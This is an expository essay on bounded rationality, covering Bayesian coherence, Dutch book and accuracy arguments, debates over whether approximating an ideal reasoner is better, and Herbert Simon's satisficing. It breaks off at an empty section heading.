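# Bounded rationality and the limits of approximating an ideal reasoning procedure

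## What an ideal reasoning procedure demands

Bounded rationality is rationality for agents who have limited information, time and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the American economist Herbert Simon coined the term in the 1950s, when he proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one with the abilities of a real organism. The perfectly rational agent has complete information about its options, foresees what each will lead to, and can solve any optimisation problem involved in finding the best one. No person meets this standard, and philosophers and economists disagree about what people should do instead, particularly about whether someone who cannot carry out the best method of reasoning should come as close to it as possible.

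An ideal procedure is a method of reasoning that is provably best under assumptions that ignore the resources that thinking uses. The standard example is to revise beliefs by Bayesian updating and make choices by maximising expected utility.

### Credences and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that the train will be late has a credence of 0.8 that it will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms for credences that most Bayesians accept. One, Probabilism, governs credences at a single time and requires them to obey the laws of probability. Given a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, no credence may fall below 0, the credences in the possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities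 that make it true. Credences that meet these conditions are coherent. Coherence concerns only how opinions fit together, so a person with credence 0.99 that the moon is hollow and 0.01 that it is not is coherent.

One argument for coherence uses betting. Suppose a person has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and will pay up to $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true and up to $30 for the same bet on the negation. If she buys both at those prices, she pays $105 and collects $100 whether or not the proposition is true, so she is certain to lose $5. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Critics reply that a person who hates gambling may refuse good bets without any fault in her beliefs, and that avoiding a loss of money is a practical reason to be coherent, although coherence was supposed to be a norm of belief.

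A different argument therefore appeals to accuracy, which the Brier score measures. The score is the sum of the squared gaps between a person's credences and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, so a lower score is better. For the person just described, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.30)² = 0.1525 if the proposition is true and 0.75² + 0.70² = 1.0525 if it is false. If she lowers both credences by 0.025, to 0.725 and 0.275, they sum to 1. Her score then falls to 0.15125 if the proposition is true and to 1.05125 if it is false, so she is slightly more accurate either way. This is an instance of the accuracy-dominance argument, which the philosopher James Joyce put forward in 1998. It holds that for any incoherent set of credences, there is another set that is sure to be more accurate.

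### Updating and choosing

The other core norm, the Principle of Conditionalization, governs how credences change over time. A reasoner who learns some evidence sets the credence in every possibility it excludes to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Odds are often easier to work with. Bayesian updating then means multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

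Suppose a mechanic has a credence of 0.1 that a pump is faulty, so the prior odds are 1:9. A warning light comes on. The light comes on for 90% of faulty pumps and 10% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying 1:9 by 9 gives even odds, so the mechanic's credence in a fault rises to 0.5. Working through the credences directly takes longer but gives the same result. Before the light came on, the credence in "faulty and light" was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the credence in "sound and light" was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The light rules out the cases in which it stays off, and the two remaining credences, being equal, scale up to 0.5 each.

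Neither norm determines the prior, the credence a reasoner starts with. A mechanic who started at odds of 1:99 and saw the same light would end at 1:11, a credence of about 0.08, and would have followed both norms as faithfully as her colleague. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias.

Deciding what to do requires utilities as well as credences. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If utility is measured in euros, a gamble that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to zero. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility,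 for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. The preferences must rank all the options without cycles, and no option may be infinitely better than another. A preference for one prospect over another must also survive when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with some third prospect.

Together, the two parts make a complete method. If a new pump costs €200 and a failure on the road costs €1,000, then at a credence of 0.1 that the old pump will fail, the expected loss from leaving it alone is €100, and the mechanic should leave it. At 0.5 the expected loss is €500, and she should replace it.

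### What the calculation costs

The mechanic had one hypothesis and one piece of evidence, but the number of credences the procedure requires grows quickly as propositions are added. A full probability distribution over n yes/no propositions assigns a credence to each of the 2^n combinations of answers. Since the credences sum to 1, the last follows from the others, which leaves 2^n − 1 numbers to fix. That is 3 numbers for two propositions, 1,048,575 for 20, and about 2 × 10^90 for 300, which is very few opinions for an adult. The reasoner must also revise these numbers after learning something new. When a reasoner with 20 propositions learns that one of them is true, the credences for half of the million or so combinations drop to zero and the rest need rescaling.

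Treating the propositions as independent of one another reduces the requirement to 300 numbers for 300 propositions. But a reasoner who does this can never learn anything about one proposition from another, which was the purpose of the procedure. Less drastic shortcuts exist, but the general problem remains intractable because the number of steps any known method needs grows too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to carry them out.

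The difficulty remains even if we give up numbers and keep only plain beliefs. Christopher Cherniak pointed out in 1986 that the seemingly modest demand to avoid inconsistent beliefs is a problem for someone with as few as 140 logically independent beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* uses his argument as its opening example. A truth table for 140 propositions has about 1.4 × 10^42 rows, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would need about 4 × 10^25 years to check them all.

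Coherence also requires more precision than people have. In the strict theory, a credence is a single real number, and a reasoner's credences must fit together exactly. Coherence requires logical omniscience too, meaning that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it believes. This requirement comes directly from the laws of probability. A logical truth is true in every possibility, and the credences in the possibilities sum to 1, so the credence in a logical truth must be 1, however long its proof. By the same reasoning, the credence in a logical falsehood must be 0.

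In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, showed what is odd about this by imagining a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. Suppose the prize is $10 if the digit is a 7, and computing the digit would cost $50. Most people would see no reason to favor any of the ten possible digits, adopt a credence of 0.1, and pay up to $1 for the bet. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so the theory permits only a credence of 1 or 0, and to find out which is right the person must spend five times the value of the prize. Savage thought that some departures from the theory were "inevitable, and some even laudable". He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected, though he could not prove it, that any such allowance would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who took up the problem, stressed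 that it is entirely general.

In 1915 Albert Einstein derived from his new theory of general relativity a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he became more confident in the theory. He had learned only that his theory implied an old observation, which a logically omniscient physicist would have known from the start. On a strict reading, conditionalization does not allow this change in Einstein's credence, though nearly everyone regards it as reasonable.

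Statisticians and philosophers have answered Savage in several ways. I. J. Good, a British statistician, suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit and withholds it, since one can be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. This allows a credence of 0.1, but the credence is now about the accomplice rather than the digit, and there is still no rule for when computing is worth the money. Bruno de Finetti proposed admitting only states of affairs that someone could verify by a finite procedure. Some Bayesians relax Probabilism so that a person may have no credence in some propositions. This does little to help Savage's bettor, who needs a credence to price the bet, and any credence in a logical truth must still be 1. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept the old standard and introduced an index of how far a set of credences departs from it. Their approach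 treats ordinary reasoners as complying imperfectly with the standard, so it makes sense to ask whether a smaller departure is an improvement.

### From a standard to advice

A standard of reasoning may be correct even if nobody can meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality uses arithmetic to distinguish three easily confused kinds of theory. A descriptive theory of arithmetic explains how people add and multiply, including their mistakes. A normative theory specifies what counts as a correct answer, as Peano's axioms do for the natural numbers. A prescriptive theory recommends how to get better at arithmetic, and it has to take account of both the axioms and the learner. A good course for children therefore differs from a good course for adults, and neither would sensibly begin with the axioms, although 7 + 5 is 12 for both groups.

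The same separation applies to belief and choice. Good and Simon were among the first to draw attention to the effort that maximising expected utility requires, but both kept it as the normative standard in their early writings. They objected to using the standard as an instruction. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, raises a similar objection to the regularity principle, which forbids giving any coherent hypothesis a probability of zero. Some philosophers have taken this principle as a formal version of open-mindedness. Greco argues that only an ideally rational, logically omniscient agent could comply with it, so it is a poor model of humility for people, whose humility consists partly in recognising that they are not such agents.

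Advice based on an ideal reasoning procedure usually tells people to carry out as much of it as they can. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, calls this the Approximation Thesis, the view that the more closely a reasoner approximates the ideal, the better. He also shows that "approximating an ideal" has at least four meanings, which can lead to conflicting advice.

Approximation may mean closeness of variables, that is, bringing each of several quantities as near as possible to the best value the ideal assigns it. Suppose Anna and Bob both know that an event has an objective probability of 0.5, so each ought to have a credence of 0.5. Anna's credence is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.1, so their squared distances from the ideal are 0.0001 and 0.16. The Brier score instead measures squared distance from the truth, so in a single case the credence further from the ideal can score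 better, as Bob's does if the event does not happen. Over many such events Anna does better, with an average squared error of about 0.25 against Bob's 0.41.

Approximation may also mean closeness in value, or getting a result nearly as good as the best possible one. Daoust draws a curve to show that getting closer to the ideal in its variables doesn't always mean getting closer in value. The curve is like a low hill and a high hill with a valley between them, where height represents value and the summit of the high hill is the ideal. A walker on the side of the low hill facing the valley gets nearer to the ideal by walking downhill, but she loses height until she reaches the valley floor. If she can cross the valley, the loss is temporary. If something stops her at the valley floor, she would have done best to turn away from the ideal and climb the low hill.

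Another way to approximate an ideal world is to reproduce as many of its features as possible. Suppose that in the ideal world 100 guests come to a party and there is cake for 100, but in fact nobody comes. Baking cake for 100 would reproduce a feature of the ideal world, but it would be absurd. The forum post *Against strong bayesianism* contains a dialogue about a reasoner in much the same position. One speaker wants to copy the ideal Bayesian feature by feature, by updating on the fact that a thought has just occurred to him, making each hypothesis a description of the entire universe, and calculating his credences to as many significant digits as he can. Each time, his companion tells him that it is too hard or not worth doing.

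The party goes better if approximating the ideal means preserving the relationships between its parts. Suppose the ideal is 100 guests per host and one piece of cake per guest. If no guests can come, the host can't meet the first ratio but can still meet the second by providing no cake, which is the right amount. Coherence is also a matter of relationships, since it constrains how credences relate to one another but leaves their particular values open.

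The plausibility of the Approximation Thesis depends on which of these senses of approximation it uses. If approximating the ideal means coming close to it in value, the thesis is trivially true, because a closer approximation is by definition a better result, and it gives no guidance on how to reason. If it means sharing features with the ideal, the uneaten cake is a counterexample. The thesis could guide a limited reasoner, and might be true, if it concerns closeness of variables or shared relationships. On these versions, someone who cannot carry out Bayesian updating and maximise expected utility should bring her credences as near as she can to the ideal ones, or satisfy as many of the ideal relationships among them as she can, and each step in that direction will leave her better off. The theory of the second best, a result from welfare economics, gives a reason to doubt even these versions.

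## The view that closer to the ideal is better

In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda defended coherence as an ideal even for people who cannot achieve it. He compared it to the specification for a cylinder. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but she still needs the specification, because the closer a part comes to a true cylinder, the better it fits into the machine. Similarly, a person whose credences break the laws of probability can still judge some sets of credences better than others by how nearly they cohere. She ought to make her own more coherent if her abilities improve, and she has a reason to improve them.

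Zynda was answering critics who hold that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. A defender of coherence could answer them by treating it as a standard for judging people rather than a duty, but a pass-or-fail standard would still class almost everyone as irrational, the careful forecaster along with the crank. Degrees of coherence would separate the two, provided the analogy with machine parts holds in two respects. There must be a definite measure of closeness, since a part can fail to be a cylinder in many ways, and closer must mean better. Closer is obviously better for machine parts, because badly shaped ones jam and wear out, but the same claim about credences needs an argument.

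### The ideal as a standard

Jennifer Rose Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends the study of ideal reasoning by examining the word "ought". A person ought to do whatever she does in the best of the open possibilities, which depends on how we rank the possibilities and which facts we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock, but given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the same library rules. Similarly, a person ought never to lose evidence, but given that she has forgotten some, she ought to have credences that fit what she remembers. On this account, ideal and everyday standards of reasoning share one ranking and differ only in how many human limitations they hold fixed.

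Carr argues that the top of this ranking deserves special attention because only the top does not depend on convention. Everyday standards excuse a poor memory and slow calculation, but not prejudice or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. Yet all of these are common and people can improve on them to some extent, so the line could have been drawn elsewhere. Everyday standards also reject some perfect inferences. Carr imagines someone who goes straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, but most people would call it a lucky guess. According to Carr, people need shared standards to learn from one another's testimony, and standards simple enough for a community to adopt leave out many good inferences.

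This example also shows that Carr's defence gives little support to the Approximation Thesis. An ideal reasoner could make the leap to Lagrange's theorem, so making it brings a person closer to the ideal in that respect, but it also makes her less rational by everyday standards. Carr accepts this and holds that the second-best state need not be the one nearest to the best.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, makes the bolder claim that Bayesian theory will explain both the successes and the failures of whatever approximation a reasoner uses, even if she cannot compute the Bayesian answer. For example, the mechanic's warning light comes on nine times as often for faulty pumps as for sound ones. If she ignores how common faults are, she will have a credence of 0.9 in a fault whenever the light comes on. That is correct in a garage where half the pumps are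 faulty, because the prior odds are 1:1 and multiplying by them changes nothing. Where only a tenth are faulty, the correct credence is 0.5, so her shortcut makes her far too confident.

Richard Ngo criticises Yudkowsky's position in *Against strong bayesianism*, but the Approximation Thesis does not follow even if Yudkowsky is right. A theory can explain why a shortcut works in one situation and fails in another without implying that shortcuts closer to the full calculation always work better.

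In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel tries to supply the missing argument. She first identifies a value that coherent credences secure and incoherent ones fall short of, then finds a way to measure how much of that value a person has. Finally, she chooses a measure of distance from coherence on which getting closer brings more of the value. She applies this strategy to protection from certain loss and to accuracy, which correspond to the two classic arguments for coherence. Daoust later used her model to argue that a partial step towards the ideal can be a mistake.

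### Certain loss

The Dutch book argument treats credences as fair prices. A person with credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not would therefore pay a bookmaker $1.20 for two tickets, one that returns $1 if it rains and one that returns $1 if it stays dry. Only one ticket can pay out, so she loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If her credences summed to less than 1, the bookmaker would profit by buying the tickets from her instead.

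Only incoherent credences expose a person to a Dutch book. If her credences are coherent, then by those credences each ticket bought or sold at its fair price has an expected gain of zero, and so does any combination of such tickets. A combination that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so there cannot be one.

We can turn this into a matter of degree only if we limit the stakes, because the bookmaker could otherwise double the loss by selling twice as many tickets. Staffel caps the stake of each bet at $1. De Bona and Staffel (2021) explain in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that, with this cap, the largest sure loss equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, measured as the sum of the changes needed to reach them. The person with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 must remove a total of 0.2, which matches her loss of $0.20. If she moves to 0.65 and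 0.45, a bookmaker can take only $0.10 from her.

This gives a clear sense in which a smaller departure from the ideal is better than a larger one, but it does not settle how she should change her credences. She could lower both by 0.1, lower only her credence in rain to 0.5, or lower only her credence in no rain to 0.3. Each change removes the entire possible loss, but the accuracy argument distinguishes between them.

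### Guaranteed accuracy

The accuracy argument starts from the view that accuracy is the only thing that makes credences good as credences. It then needs a measure of inaccuracy, and some measures are unsuitable. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in rain, and her penalty is the absolute difference between her credence and the truth value (1 if it rains, 0 if it doesn't). If she keeps her credence at 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she claimed to be certain of rain, it would be only 0.3, so she would expect a lower penalty for being more confident than she thinks she should be.

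The Brier score removes the incentive by squaring the gaps. Her expected penalty is then 0.21 if she keeps 0.7, 0.22 if she moves to 0.8, and 0.3 if she moves to 1. A measure is strictly proper if a person with coherent credences always expects her own credences to score better than any others. The Brier score is one of many strictly proper measures.

The remaining premise is that no rational person's credences are sure to be less accurate than some alternative. Coherent credences meet this condition on any strictly proper measure. If an alternative were more accurate in every possible case, a person with coherent credences would expect it to be more accurate than her own, which strict propriety rules out. Joyce showed that incoherent credences never meet the condition.

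As it stands, the argument doesn't show whether a person who cannot become fully coherent gains anything by getting closer to coherence. De Bona and Staffel filled this gap in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017). They proved that if a person moves in a straight line from her incoherent credences towards the nearest coherent ones, every step makes her less incoherent and more accurate in every possible case. The measure of distance has to match the measure of inaccuracy. For the Brier score, the nearest coherent credences are those that require the smallest sum of squared changes.

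The nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6 and 0.4. The table follows the person as she moves there.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry | Largest sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.340 | 0.740 | $0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.725 | $0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 | $0.00 |

A graph shows why. Each pair of credences is a point, with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), which represents rain, to (0, 1), which represents no rain. The Brier score is the squared distance from a person's point to whichever end turns out to be true. The nearest coherent pair is where a perpendicular from (0.7, 0.5) meets the line. Moving along that perpendicular towards the line brings the point closer to every point on the line,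 including both ends. If it rains, the original score is 0.34. By Pythagoras's theorem, this is the sum of 0.02, the squared length of the perpendicular, and 0.32, the squared distance from its foot to the rain end. The perpendicular is the same for both ends, so moving to the line lowers the score by exactly 0.02 whether or not it rains.

The first steps toward coherence also improve accuracy the most. Halfway to coherence, the person has already gained 0.015 of the available 0.02 in accuracy and avoided half of the possible loss. This is encouraging for someone who will never become fully coherent, and it is the best result that defenders of approximation have.

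### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem covers movement in only one direction. The pair 0.2 and 0.8 is coherent, but if it rains its Brier score is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, nearly four times the score of the incoherent pair 0.7 and 0.5. If it stays dry, the coherent pair scores 0.08, far better than the incoherent one. A person who moved to 0.2 and 0.8 would become coherent, but their accuracy would depend much more on the weather.

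Even a modest correction can make her less accurate. Suppose she keeps her credence of 0.7 in rain and lowers her credence in no rain to 0.3. She is now coherent and safe from the bookmaker. Her score falls to 0.18 if it rains, but it rises from 0.74 to 0.98 if it stays dry. Among coherent pairs, only those with a credence in rain between about 0.588 and 0.608 are more accurate than her original pair whether or not it rains. De Bona and Staffel recognise this limitation and conclude that becoming more coherent and becoming more accurate are compatible but not equivalent aims.

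This matters most when we compare people. Suppose one forecaster has credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and another has 0.25 and 0.8. The first pair sums to 1.2 and the second to 1.05, so the second forecaster is much nearer to coherence. Neither pair lies on the other's path to its nearest coherent pair, and if it rains the second forecaster scores about 1.20 and the first 0.34, where lower is better. The theorem gives no reason to call the second forecaster better in any respect. But Zynda's machinist can compare any two parts, and a defence of coherence along the same lines should let us compare any two people.

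Every such comparison can be expressed in terms of accuracy, as the largest gain a forecaster could guarantee herself, whatever the weather, by switching to other credences. The first forecaster can guarantee a gain of 0.02 by moving to 0.6 and 0.4, and no alternative guarantees more. To see why, suppose the probability of rain is 0.6. Her present credences then have an expected score of 0.6 × 0.34 + 0.4 × 0.74 = 0.50. The lowest possible expected score is 0.48, which belongs to 0.6 and 0.4 because the Brier score is strictly proper. An alternative that lowered her score by more than 0.02 in both kinds of weather would have an expected score below 0.48, which is impossible.

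Her guaranteed gain is therefore 0.02, which is also her squared distance from coherence. More generally, for any strictly proper measure that is continuous and adds up the penalties for separate credences, a person's distance from coherence equals the greatest guaranteed improvement in accuracy available to them. For the second forecaster, that improvement is only 0.00125.

To conclude that the second forecaster is better, we need a further principle, such as Graded Accuracy Dominance: a person who passes up less guaranteed accuracy is, at least in some sense, epistemically better than one who passes up more. Since incoherence and the guaranteed accuracy passed up are measured in the same way, anyone who accepts this principle can treat every reduction in incoherence as an improvement of some kind, while anyone who rejects it must hold that some reductions are not improvements in any sense.

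The argument for the principle comes from ordinary choices. Suppose one person picks an option that will give her at least 90 units less than another available option, whatever happens. A second person picks an option that will give him 1 unit less than an alternative, whatever happens. The first person seems to be the worse decision-maker, even if she ends up with more by luck.

The graded principle has some appeal, but less than the principle it extends. Someone whose credences are certain to be less accurate than an alternative has a reason to switch to it. The graded principle gives the first forecaster no reason to adopt the second's credences, which might turn out to be much less accurate than her own. It compares the size of two people's oversights, and someone who makes a small oversight can still be badly wrong about the weather.

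### When the reasoner has evidence

A guarantee of greater accuracy is most useful to someone who has nothing else to go on. Jason Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* (2022) examines a case in which someone has relevant evidence. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He rightly has credence 0.2 in heads, but he also has credence 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, and adopting it is certain to lower his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.5. But it would also replace his correct credence in heads with an incorrect one. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson had raised the example as a worry about Joyce's argument, and Joyce replied that Joshua should go back to his evidence and adopt 0.2 and 0.8.

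Even if Joshua can only go halfway, he should still move towards 0.2 and 0.8. That takes him to 0.2 and 0.5, where his score is 0.89 if the coin lands heads and 0.29 if it lands tails. Moving halfway to the nearest coherent pair would take him to 0.35 and 0.35, where his score is 0.545 either way. Only the second move is certain to improve on his current score of 0.68. But tails is four times as likely as heads, so the first move has an expected score of 0.41, which is much better than 0.545. Joshua knows the chances, so he has good reason to give up the certainty of improving.

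The case creates a greater difficulty for the betting side of Staffel's argument. Suppose Joshua must choose between two options. The first is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the second is worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. The second has the higher expected utility for anyone whose credence in heads is below one third. Joshua's credence in heads is 0.2, so if he acts on it he picks the second option, which has an expected utility of 4.6 by the true chances. As he moves towards credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, he becomes steadily less vulnerable to a bookmaker, but once his credence in heads passes one third he switches to the first option, whose expected utility is only 3.8. Acting on his credence in tails instead would not help, because it would have to be above two thirds for him to choose the second option, and it never rises above one half.

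Konek concludes that how much a person could lose to a Dutch book is a poor measure of how well her credences guide her actions. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be coherent, and so equally safe from Dutch books, but the forecaster will make much better decisions. Konek therefore proposes to measure the practical value of credences by how much utility people lose, on average, when they act on those credences.

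Suppose a person will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. With a credence of 0.7 in rain, she buys whenever the price is below $0.70. If it rains, she misses a profit at higher prices, which costs her $0.045 averaged over all possible prices. If it stays dry, she loses whatever she paid, an average of $0.245. For a credence of x, these average losses are (1 − x)²/2 and x²/2, half of the Brier penalties. When every price is equally likely, greater accuracy therefore means smaller average losses, and a person who moves from credences of 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 improves on both whether or not it rains.

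Other mixtures of decisions lead to other measures. For example, if very low and very high prices are much more common than middle ones, the average loss can match the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Konek proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any measure built this way is strictly proper. He also proves that a person can always move towards coherence in a way that is sure to improve both her accuracy and her decisions, provided the two are measured in similar enough ways.

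That condition can fail. Suppose we measure accuracy by the spherical score, another strictly proper measure, and practical value by the logarithmic score. For someone with credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, no small step towards coherence guarantees a gain on both measures. Konek does not try to show that real reasoners satisfy the condition, and his proof covers only a single proposition and its negation. The mixture of decisions a person faces also changes between situations, so the condition may hold for her in some situations but not in others.

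Staffel responded to Konek in *Replies to Fitelson and Konek* (2022), but her book had already limited her claim. In it, she says her theory evaluates credences and cannot by itself settle how a particular person should change them, which also depends on the person's evidence and on whether the change is worth the mental effort. Joshua's case is consistent with that evaluative claim, because he still has a route to coherence that brings guaranteed benefits. But it undermines the advice people usually draw from the claim, which is to take the shortest route.

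### Learning with incoherent credences

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Boris Babic accepts that less incoherent people are less vulnerable to Dutch books, but he doubts that degrees of incoherence measure how rational someone is. If a forecaster gives a sensible 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, we don't usually think less of the forecaster. Babic similarly proposes that if one person is more coherent than another and both respond diligently to the same new evidence, their ranking should not reverse merely through luck in what the evidence turned out to be.

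He claims that degrees of incoherence break this rule. Suppose a coin is weighted to land either heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. Ruth has credence 0.55 in each possibility, for a total of 1.1. Sam has credence 0.9 that the coin favors heads and 0.3 that it favors tails, for a total of 1.2, so he is less coherent than Ruth. They toss the coin once and multiply each credence by the probability of the result, as Bayesian updating requires, but they do not rescale the credences afterwards. If the coin lands heads, Sam's credences sum to 0.84 and Ruth's to 0.55, so Sam is now much nearer to coherence and counts as more rational. If it lands tails, Sam's sum to 0.36 and Ruth's again to 0.55, so Ruth is still more coherent and counts as more rational.

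The objection depends on leaving out the rescaling, which is the last step of ordinary updating. If Ruth and Sam had taken that step, both would have become perfectly coherent whatever the result. Babic leaves it out deliberately because he wants to know how incoherent people fare when they learn, and rescaling would remove their incoherence. He adds that rescaling would not change their conclusions about the coin.

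But even someone who starts with perfectly coherent credences can lose money by leaving the step out. De Bona and Staffel give a betting example, which we can illustrate with weather. A person has credence 0.4 that tomorrow will be windy and wet, 0.4 that it will be windy and dry, and 0.2 that it will be calm. If she learns that it is windy, she should raise her credence in wet weather to 0.5, but she plans to leave it at 0.4.

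A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her two tickets today. One costs $0.40 and pays $1 if it is windy and wet, and the other costs $0.08 and pays $0.40 if it is calm. If the day is calm, she gets back $0.40 of her $0.48. If it is windy, the bookmaker offers to buy a ticket from her for $0.40 that pays $1 if it is wet. She accepts because her credence is still 0.4. If it is then wet, the $1 she wins on her first ticket goes to the bookmaker, so she loses $0.08 whether the day is calm or windy. This suggests that some of the instability Babic finds comes from the way his agents update, rather than from the idea of approximate coherence.

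Babic starts with a way of updating and uses it to cast doubt on approximate coherence. De Bona and Staffel describe their response as doing the opposite, starting from approximate coherence to work out how incoherent people should update. They propose that a person should plan her updates to add as little as possible to the sure loss she already faces. For coherent people, this amounts to ordinary conditionalization.

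They illustrate the problem with two agents, Jane and Clara, whose credences we can again take to be about the weather. Both have credence 0.4 in "windy and wet", 0.4 in "windy and dry", 0.9 in "windy" and 0.1 in "calm". These credences are incoherent because the first two should add up to the third. Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in wet weather if she learns that it is windy, and Clara plans to have 0.3. Either plan would make them coherent about whether it is wet, but Jane's fits her present opinions better. The coherent credences nearest to theirs, measured by total change, all put the probability of wet weather, given wind, between about 0.44 and 0.56. Jane's plan falls within that range and does not increase her possible loss, while Clara's falls outside it and increases hers.

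Babic expects that anyone who values approximate coherence will probably have to give up ordinary Bayesian updating, and he calls for research on what should replace it. He considers giving it up a drawback of the view, but De Bona and Staffel are willing to accept it. They offer their rule as a way to tell good updates from bad ones, whatever process a person uses to arrive at them, and not as instructions for a person to follow.

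## The view that limited reasoners should search until an option is good enough

De Bona and Staffel's rule assesses updates by their results and doesn't specify how a person arrives at them. Herbert Simon started with the process, asking how someone who has incomplete knowledge and calculates slowly could reach a decision. He based his account of rational choice on the answer, which was to look through the options until one is good enough and then take it.

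### The agent Simon wanted to replace

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people do the calculations of a perfectly rational agent in choices of any complexity. He admitted that they might do them unconsciously, but without evidence he thought it reasonable to look for a different process.

Finding the best move in chess by full calculation can be far beyond a person. The rules are simple and the whole board is in view, so with perfect play every position is either won, drawn or lost for White. But from the middle of a game, there are about 10^24 possible sequences of eight moves by each player. Simon experimented with two middle-game positions. He looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, rather than for the best move, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each.

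Any theory of rational choice treats a person's top running speed as a fixed limit on what she can do. Simon proposed treating her speed of calculation the same way. Zynda's machinist also has limits, but they don't affect the specification she works to. Simon's proposal concerned how to act rationally within one's limits, which he thought was a separate question from how to extend them.

### Judging the process of choosing

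According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s helped turn economic theory away from how people reason and towards what they choose, and Simon believed this was where the theory had gone wrong.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon calls behaviour substantively rational if it suits a person's goals in her circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Suppose a shopper wants the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional limits. Given the foods' prices and nutritional contents, the right answer is the same for every shopper with that goal. If she finds it by drawing foods out of a hat, her diet is substantively rational but her procedure is foolish. If she works sensibly through a price list and misses the cheapest diet by a few cents, her procedure may still be rational.

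The distinction matters most when nobody can find the best answer. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 trips to choose from, and a machine that measured a billion a second would need almost two years to measure them. Much quicker methods exist, but no known method is quick for every map. Simon saw no point in prescribing a solution that no procedure could find with acceptable effort. A theory of rationality for such problems should instead recommend efficient ways to find good solutions.

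The two kinds of assessment can also differ for ordinary mistakes. In one type of experiment Simon described, people predict the next symbol in a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are of one kind and 30% of another. Someone who always predicts the common symbol will be right 70% of the time. Most people look for a pattern and predict the common symbol about 70% of the time, so they are right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Their predictions are plainly worse as choices, but whether looking for a pattern is a bad procedure depends on how often the sequences people meet outside the laboratory contain one.

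### How satisficing works

Simon called his alternative satisficing. The searcher begins with an aspiration level, the standard that an option must meet. She examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it, without asking whether a later one would have been better. Her aspiration level rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. A persistent searcher may look more widely for new options before she lowers her standard.

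Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. An obvious objection is that this rule ignores the difference between $16,000 and $25,000. Simon replied that a seller often has to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives, so she doesn't have both offers to choose between.

Satisficing also spares people a comparison that maximising expected utility requires. A person choosing between jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasant work and prestige, and have no idea how much salary would make up for a worse climate. A maximiser has to settle these trade-offs before she can rank the jobs, whereas a satisficer only needs to set a minimum for each feature and take the first job that meets them all. But the satisficer will refuse a job that falls just short on climate, even if it is far better in every other way.

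How well a simple rule works depends on the surroundings as well as the searcher. In a companion paper of 1956, Simon imagined an animal that needs only food, which lies scattered in small heaps. If food is common enough and the animal can store enough energy to last between meals, it can survive by wandering until it sees a heap and then heading for it, without ranking all the possible paths.

### A search problem

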